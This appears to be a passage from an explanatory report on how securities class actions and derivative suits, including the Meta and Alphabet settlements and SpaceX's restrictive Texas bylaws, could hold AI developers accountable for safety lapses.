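| Listed companies sued | 2.2% in the first half of 2026, or 4.4% at an annual rate | Cornerstone Research |
| AI-related suits | 15 in the first half of 2026, against 16 in all of 2025 | Cornerstone Research |
| Dismissals | 139 in 2025, up from 105 in 2024 | Cooley |
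| Median settlement | $17.3 million in 2025 | Cornerstone Research |

Over the long run, judges have dismissed roughly half of shareholder suits. In the first half of 2026, dismissals fell slightly and settlements grew, according to Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026). These dismissal figures are counts, so they don't give an investor's odds. The ten largest settlements accounted for more than half of the money from settlements in 2025.

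Securities class actions almost never reach a jury. Three did in the first half of 2026, the first year since 2009 with more than one, and investors won one. In that case, a jury found in March that Elon Musk had made misleading statements about fake accounts on Twitter while he was buying the company.

The AI suits are few but involve very large companies. In the first half of 2026, they made up 13% of filings, excluding merger suits, but 73% of the market value lost by the companies sued. Two of the 15 AI suits accounted for most of that 73%. Investors could recover far less than these losses, because Cornerstone counts the entire fall in a company's value, whatever caused it.

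Most securities suits are about business results. Flores, Starykh and Velikova found in *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* that 43% of the suits filed in 2025 alleged that a company had missed its own earnings forecasts. Cornerstone sorts AI suits by the defendant's business, such as developing AI, running data centers or making chips, and has no category for model safety. No shareholder suit over the safety of a frontier model appears to have produced a ruling or settlement by early December 2026.

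The closest precedent at an AI developer is a suit over a security flaw at Google. In 2018 the company found that its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, and it told nobody outside the company until *The Wall Street Journal* reported the flaw months later. Investors sued, and in 2024 a judge approved a $350 million settlement, of which the lawyers received 19% (Bloomberg Law, *Alphabet $350 Million Investor Accord, Legal Fees Approved*, 2024).

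Suppose investors bought 200 million Acme shares after its annual report repeated the false claim about testing. At $15 a share, they could claim at most $3 billion. If Acme settled for $350 million and the lawyers took 19%, about $283 million would be left for investors. The pension fund, which bought 10,000 of the shares, would get about $14,000 of its maximum claim of $150,000.

The fund might not get that far. After Boeing's door-plug accident, Rhode Island's treasurer led a class action alleging that Boeing had misled investors about safety. In July 2026 a federal appeals court reversed an order letting the investors sue as a class, because they had not explained how they would calculate the alleged lies' effect on Boeing's share price on each day of the period. Acme's share price fell $15 because of the break-in, the lost bank contract and the discovery that Acme had lied about testing.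 Acme would argue that only the last counted, and the fund's expert would need a method for separating the three effects.

### What the Meta suit won

Cornerstone's figures leave out derivative suits, so they don't measure how often oversight claims succeed. Most oversight claims fail before the plaintiffs get any discovery. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) reports that the first one to reach trial did so in July 2025, 29 years after the *Caremark* decision. The defendants were Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta directors and officers.

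The suit began in April 2018, after the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of about 87 million Facebook users. Meta later paid $5 billion to settle with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The shareholders argued that the directors had caused this loss by ignoring an earlier FTC privacy order. They also alleged that the board had overpaid to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability.

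The shareholders who sued Meta got far more evidence than most shareholders see. According to PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures*, their first demands for records under section 220 produced about 34,000 pages. After the judge refused to dismiss the main claims in 2023, discovery produced more than nine million pages, and the lawyers questioned 27 witnesses under oath.

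The shareholders had sought at least $7 billion. They settled for $190 million after one day of testimony, so Zuckerberg never had to testify at the trial. The settlement is less than 3% of what they had sought, and about what Meta's advertising business brings in every eight hours. Insurers will pay it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The money goes to Meta, less a fee for the shareholders' lawyers, who planned to ask for up to 30%.

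The reforms in Meta's settlement may matter more than the money, but outsiders can't easily judge them. Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement* reports that Meta must strengthen its privacy oversight and whistleblower protections. The public version of the agreement left out the details, according to PPC Land. Meta also acknowledged that the suit was a significant factor in its decision to appoint several new independent directors after 2018.

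### What the Alphabet suit won

The Alphabet suit produced reforms but no payment. Two public pension funds, in Detroit and in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, used their inspection rights to get board papers on antitrust investigations of Google. They sued in December 2021, alleging that the directors and founders had exposed the company to monopoly cases. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action* sets out the main terms:

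- Alphabet must spend at least $500 million on compliance over a period of up to ten years.
- Its board must create a risk and compliance committee.
- Groups of senior managers must support that committee.

Most of the $500 million reported in headlines about Alphabet's settlement was probably not new money. At a hearing in July 2025, Judge Rita Lin asked how much Alphabet already spent on compliance. Its lawyer, Boris Feldman, could give figures for only one project, which had cost $11 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024. The promised $500 million averages $50 million a year over ten years, less than that project alone cost in 2024. Lin concluded that the settlement would not significantly change Alphabet's spending on compliance (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *In re Alphabet, Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, hearing transcript,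 2025).

She valued the committee more. Until then, compliance had gone through the board's audit committee, which the shareholders' lawyer, Patrick Coughlin, said was mainly concerned with the accounts. He said that the board's minutes recorded warnings about Google's contracts but nothing changed afterwards, and that other problems never reached the board. Feldman agreed that the committee was the main achievement and doubted that Alphabet would have accepted it without the suit. But Lin pointed out that the shareholders had accused insiders of capturing the board, and the committee doesn't address that directly.

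Judge Lin gave final approval on 30 September 2025. She awarded the lawyers $37 million, less than half of the $80 million they requested (Eslinger, *Alphabet Judge OKs $500M Investor Deal But Slashes Fee Ask*, 2025). She had earlier complained about paying them to read documents produced in other people's lawsuits. Her court can still enforce the settlement, so Alphabet can't quietly drop the committee (Bloomberg Law, *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms*, 2025).

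The settlement could affect AI indirectly. Feldman said that in two years most of the $500 million might go toward complying with European AI regulation. A board compliance committee is also a natural place to send reports required by AI laws such as California's SB 53, but it would have less reason to discuss a danger that no law covers.

### How SpaceX limits shareholder suits

In June 2026 SpaceX went public with bylaws that forbid class actions and most derivative suits. Two changes in 2025, one at the SEC and one in Texas, made this possible.

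Before a company can sell shares in an IPO, its registration statement must take effect, and the company normally asks the SEC to set the date. For decades, the SEC's staff could use this step to keep out clauses that force shareholders to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. About thirty years ago, the staff made a company remove such a clause before it could sell its shares, according to *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026). The article appeared in Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog run by Ballard Spahr, a law firm that advises companies on these clauses.

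Weil's *The SEC's New Policy Statement Regarding Effectiveness Of Registration Statements* (2025) explains that the SEC ended that practice on 17 September 2025 by three votes to one. The SEC reasoned that federal law generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements and that its own job is to ensure companies disclose them. It did not decide whether any particular clause is valid. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Changes Staff's Role in Processing Registration Statements Containing Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* describes the SEC as giving up its gatekeeping role without changing its view of the clauses' merits.

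Texas's Senate Bill 29, which let Tesla require a 3% stake for derivative suits, also wrote a strong form of the business judgment rule into law. To win, a shareholder must show that a director's breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act outside the company's powers, or a knowing violation of law. Acme's engineer could argue in Delaware that the directors had consciously ignored their duty to monitor the company, but in Texas she would also have to convince a court that this was intentional misconduct.

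SpaceX had moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and it used all of these options. Its prospectus, SpaceX's *S-1/A*, describes where a shareholder must take almost any dispute with the company, its directors or Musk:

1. The shareholder must sue in the Texas Business Court, a state court that opened in 2024.
2. If another court makes a final ruling that the case can't go there, it goes to arbitration.
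3. If a court refuses to order arbitration, the case goes to the federal court in Houston or, failing that, to the local state courts.

SpaceX shareholders cannot sue as a class or ask for a jury at any of these stages. They can bring a derivative suit only if they own at least 3% of the shares, a stake worth about $53 billion at the IPO price. The IPO raised $75 billion, so investors who bought in it would have to pool more than two-thirds of the shares sold to reach 3%.

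Derivative suits are harder for xAI's investors to bring than for OpenAI's. A direct OpenAI stockholder can bring an oversight claim with one share, but a SpaceX shareholder who thinks the board has neglected safety testing at xAI needs $53 billion of stock to do so.

The ban on class actions would hurt small investors most. If Acme had SpaceX's bylaws, the pension fund would have to pursue its $150,000 claim alone, and it would probably pay an expert more than that to measure how a false statement affected the share price. A fund that had lost $200 million could still afford to sue. SpaceX warned investors that, for smaller claims, the extra cost of suing under these rules could exceed the potential recovery.

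Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, argues in Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that SpaceX designed its bylaws to send fraud claims to arbitration. Only federal courts can hear Rule 10b-5 claims, so the Texas court would have to dismiss them, and the bylaws would then require arbitration. Federal arbitration law would strongly support the ban on class actions in arbitration. Claims over the IPO prospectus would stay in the Texas court, where shareholders would have better arguments against the ban.

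Manesh also points out that arbitration has a disadvantage for SpaceX, because an arbitrator's award binds only the shareholder who brought the case, while a class settlement normally ends the claims of everyone in the class. If SpaceX misled thousands of investors, it could have to resolve the larger investors' claims separately.

### The case for the bylaws and the case against

In the prospectus, SpaceX defends the bylaws mainly on legal grounds. It says that people who buy its shares consent to the bylaws, that investors can waive their right to a federal court, and that Texas law lets the Business Court hear federal securities claims. It calls its last two positions "untested".

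The policy argument for such limits is more persuasive. In a class settlement, shareholders who kept their shares help to pay those who bought at the distorted price. A pension fund that trades constantly is sometimes in one group and sometimes in the other, and it pays lawyers either way. On this view, SpaceX's investors lose little from the limits. But the argument addresses only compensation. If class actions also discourage companies from lying, investors benefit from them even when the payments cancel out.

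In May, before SpaceX's IPO, New York's state and city comptrollers and CalPERS, California's public pension fund, wrote to the company to object to its limits on shareholder suits. *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*, published by Deminor, a company that finances investor lawsuits, quotes pension officials who thought that probably only Musk could meet the 3% ownership requirement. In June the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) urged SpaceX to drop the ban on class actions, the arbitration clause and the ownership threshold. The Council represents funds that manage about $5.2 trillion, and they would have to invest about 1% of that in SpaceX to own 3% of the company.

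The Council also pointed out that SpaceX's investors would soon be unable to trace their shares to the prospectus, which they must do to sue over it. Companies usually bar insiders from selling older shares for 180 days after an IPO. SpaceX let many of them sell some shares after its first quarterly results, so older shares would mix with those sold in the IPO within two or three months, and later buyers would lose this claim.

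The 3% rule has survived its first court test, in a case involving another company, Southwest Airlines. Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned 100 shares, objected when the airline stopped letting passengers check bags for free. He asked the board to sue, and the airline then adopted the 3% minimum. On 17 March 2026 a federal judge in Texas dismissed his suit, *Gusinsky v. Reynolds*. According to Jones Day's *Federal Court Upholds Texas's Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026), his letter to the board before the rule existed made no difference because it did not count as a lawsuit. SpaceX cited the ruling in its prospectus but warned that other shareholders could still challenge such rules.

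The ban on class actions is more vulnerable to legal challenge. Companies usually put such bans in arbitration agreements, which federal law protects. SpaceX's ban also applies in court, and Consumer Finance Monitor found very little case law on whether courts will enforce a ban outside an arbitration agreement.

OpenAI and Anthropic would have trouble copying SpaceX's limits on shareholder suits, because both are Delaware corporations. Delaware doesn't let companies use a charter or bylaw to force disputes over their internal affairs into arbitration, or require shareholders to own at least 3% of the stock before bringing a derivative suit. Either company could reincorporate in Texas, as Tesla did, or try to persuade a court that federal arbitration law overrides Delaware's arbitration ban.

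### When shareholders cannot outvote the founders

Limits on lawsuits matter more where shareholders can't replace the directors, as at Anthropic. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin own shares that carry ten votes each, and together they have just over half of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta with a much smaller part of the stock. Elon Musk had about 85% of the votes at SpaceX before its IPO, and only holders of the special shares he controls can remove him from the board or as chief executive.

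| Developer | Who controls the votes | Smallest stake for an oversight suit | Class action over false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | One share | Yes |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | One share | Yes |
| Anthropic | The seven founders, through a special share | One share | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | 3%, about $53 billion at the IPO | No, if courts uphold the bylaws |
| OpenAI (private) | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors | One share | Rarely practical without a market price |

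Alphabet's and Meta's shareholders could not have voted out the directors they blamed, but they could sue, and both companies later made changes to their boards. SpaceX's shareholders can neither vote out directors nor sue. They also have little chance of putting a proposal to a vote, because the company's bylaws require sponsors to own 3% of the voting shares and to seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes.

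Founders' control also weakens the reforms a suit can win. Page and Brin can choose who sits on Alphabet's new compliance committee, and Zuckerberg can replace any of Meta's newer directors. A settlement can require a committee to meet, but it can't make the members disagree with whoever appointed them.

### Whom the suits protect

Critics of relying on shareholder suits for safety object that the suits address harm to outsiders only when customers, courts or regulators make the company pay for it. The Meta and Alphabet suits support this objection, since both concerned harm that public authorities were already making expensive for the company. Cambridge Analytica misused the data of tens of millions of people, but the largest loss that Meta's shareholders could point to was the $5 billion payment to the FTC. Lin thought that government investigations had probably caused most of the reforms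 Alphabet offered in its settlement.

Risks that have not yet caused harm are the hardest for shareholder suits to address. Suppose Acme, a listed developer worth $100 billion, would make $2 billion in profit from an early release that carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing other people $1 trillion. The expected cost to the public is $10 billion. Shareholders can lose at most $100 billion, so their expected loss is $1 billion, and on average the release leaves them $1 billion better off. A shareholder who sued to stop it would be asking the directors to give up money that belongs to the other shareholders.

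Many of those shareholders also own parts of the companies that a disaster would hurt. An index fund that holds Acme probably also holds the hospital chain and the bank. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued in a derivative suit that Meta's directors should consider the harm their pursuit of profit does to shareholders' other investments. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company. Directors must weigh harm to others only at a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic.

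Defenders of shareholder suits reply that investors have a reason to sue over concealment even when nobody else has been hurt. Google said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the data exposed by Google+, yet Alphabet paid investors $350 million over its silence, while the users' class action settled for $7.5 million. A developer that hides a dangerous flaw in a model could also face a large claim before anyone exploits the flaw, if the news lowers its share price. This argument is strongest for listed companies, because their investors can rely on the market price.

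Shareholder suits can also deter. Directors can't tell in advance which skipped test will cost the company billions, so the threat of a suit gives them a reason to ask about all of them. Lawsuits can also be unpleasant for directors and executives even when insurers pay. In the Meta case, a judge sanctioned Sheryl Sandberg, the company's former chief operating officer, for failing to preserve evidence. Scott+Scott's *$190M Settlement Secured in Case Against Meta* says the case sent "a clear message" to powerful directors. The firm represented the shareholders and had an interest in saying so, but a deposition of several hours probably does make an impression on a director.

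Coughlin made a similar argument for Alphabet's committee. He predicted that other technology companies would copy it, much as boards began to take audit committees seriously after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. But Congress also passed a law in 2002 that required listed companies to have independent audit committees, while the Alphabet settlement doesn't oblige Microsoft or Amazon to do anything.

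Deterrence also depends on how quickly cases are resolved. Eight years passed between the first Meta complaint and the approval of the settlement, while AI developers replace their leading models every few months. An executive deciding whether to delay a release by three weeks may reasonably expect to leave the company before any judge reviews the decision.

The reply is weaker when a developer admits a danger than when it hides one. If Acme's annual report had said that the company sometimes releases models before testing is complete, the pension fund could not have claimed that the report misled it about testing. Some investors might have sold their shares, and others might have bought more because they expected Acme to beat its rivals to market. The hospital's patients would have been in the same danger.
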